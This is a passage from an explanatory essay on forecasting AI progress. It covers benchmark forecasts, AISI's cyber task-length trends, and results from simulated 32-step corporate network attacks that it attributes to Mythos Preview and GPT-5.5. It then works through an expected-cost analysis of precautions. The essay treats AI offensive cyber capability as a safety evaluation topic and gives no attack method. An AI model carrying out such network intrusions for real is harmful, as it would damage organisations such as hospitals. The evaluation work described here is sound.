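| **The same survey** | SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld in 2025 | Fairly close |
| **The same survey** | Cybench (cybersecurity) in 2025 | 20 points too low |
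| **Experts and superforecasters, reported by the Forecasting Research Institute** | MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, three older benchmarks | Too low on all three |
| **AISI, November 2025** | Cyber task length doubles every 8 months | Models of spring 2026 did much better |
| **AISI, February 2026** | Cyber task length doubles every 4.7 months | The same models did much better |

The forecasts were more often too low than too high, but these are a handful of cases that people chose to write about, so we can't infer much from them about AI forecasts in general. Some of the outcomes are also less certain than they seem. For example, the best OSWorld result for 2025 changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its comparison.

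The forecast for SWE-bench Verified may have failed because of the benchmark. If the tasks OpenAI found faulty were impossible to pass, even a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, so no agent could have reached the forecast 87%. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to make their forecast too low, because their method left out the gains that models were starting to make by using more computation on each answer. The miss therefore doesn't show that the underlying trend was wrong, just as the failed prediction about Uranus didn't show that Newton's mechanics was wrong.

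The survey's mistake on Cybench has a simpler explanation. Some respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI's writer thinks one problem was that they relied on a sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending the existing trend. If so, a simple baseline might have beaten the median forecaster.

Median forecasts can also hide large disagreements. In a later round of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found low median forecasts for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected the best model to score at least 60% by 2030.

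AISI describes its trend as an imperfect model that is "not a future prediction", so the models of spring 2026 did not refute anything it had claimed. The estimated doubling time had looked stable, since leaving out any one of the earlier models changed it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored well above the trend. Anyone who had used the trend as a forecast would have predicted too low a result for both.

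It's hard to tell how far above the trend Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were, because AISI has few tasks long enough to show where they would begin to fail. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. AISI doesn't know whether these two models are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

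### What a correct forecast leaves open

If the best agents had scored exactly 87% in January 2026, the result would have supported the trend that Pimpale and colleagues found, but it would have done little to explain why scores were rising. They see no inherent reason for a release date to affect performance. They think release dates predict scores because methods improve and computing increases over time.

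Such a score would be evidence against the view that progress was about to stop. But it would not show whether models have a single general ability or developers are improving many separate skills, since either could produce the same curve.

Developers may also train their models to do well on the test whose results people are forecasting. The forecast can then come true even if the models haven't improved as much at other work. This differs from contamination because the developer may never have used the test questions.

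To find out whether this has happened, someone could write a second coding test, matched to the public one as GSM1k was to GSM8K, and keep it secret. If models are improving at programming in general, their scores on both tests should rise together. If developers are training for the public test, scores on it should rise faster than scores on the secret one. A correct forecast of the gap between the two scores would be more informative than a correct forecast of either score.

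Success on a different kind of test also helps confirm a hypothesis. AISI's main collection consists of separate exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, but AISI also runs longer simulations called cyber ranges. In one, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

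These results make it less likely that the two models were good only at short exercises. But the simulated networks were small and had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not show how well the models would do against real, defended systems.

### Deciding before a test is possible

The most direct way to find out whether a model can break into a well-defended hospital network would be to let it try. Someone who followed Mill and waited to rule out every other explanation of the test scores might still be waiting when an attack happened. In such cases people have to act on weaker evidence than they would normally want.

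In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that we should require more evidence before accepting a hypothesis when a mistake would be more serious. We need stronger evidence to accept that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that a successful attack would cost £100 million, that the attack will happen if the model is capable of it, and that a certain precaution would prevent it. The precaution costs the same whether or not the model is capable. On average, it is worth taking if:

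probability that the model is capable × £100 million > cost of the precaution

If there is a 5% probability that a model could carry out a real attack, it's worth paying up to £5 million for a precaution. Suppose someone forecasts that the model will complete a simulated attack. A model that could carry out the real attack would complete the simulation 80% of the time, and one that could not would do so 20% of the time. If the forecast comes true, then by Bayes's rule the probability rises from 5% to about 17%, and it's worth paying up to £17 million. If the model fails, the probability falls to about 1.3%, but a precaution that costs £1 million is still worth taking.

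Even after the successful forecast, the model probably can't carry out the attack. Spending £15 million to prevent it would still be sensible, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down. The harm an attack would cause affects what we should do, but it doesn't make the model any more likely to be capable of one.

The calculation also shows when a further test is worth running. If the only available precaution costs £1 million, it is worth taking whether the model passes or fails, so the decision doesn't need to wait for the result. If it costs £10 million, it is worth taking only if the model passes, so the forecast test could prevent an expensive mistake, either paying for a precaution that isn't worth it or skipping one that is.

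False alarms can do harm beyond wasting money. AISI notes that models help defenders as well as attackers, and that defenders have reported significant advances in finding software weaknesses. Withholding a model from everyone would also withhold it from the people who could use it to repair those weaknesses. This is a reason to look first at precautions that are useful whatever the model can do. AISI recommends investing in basic security now, although it says it can't tell from its evidence when AI will reach any particular level of capability.

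A successful precaution makes the original forecast harder to check. If hospitals repair their networks and no attack follows, the warning may have been wrong, or the repairs may have worked. Evaluators could distinguish these possibilities by running the model on isolated copies of the networks from before and after the repairs. If it broke into the old copies but not the repaired ones, that would be good evidence that the warning had been right, and it would come from the kind of comparison Mill asked for.
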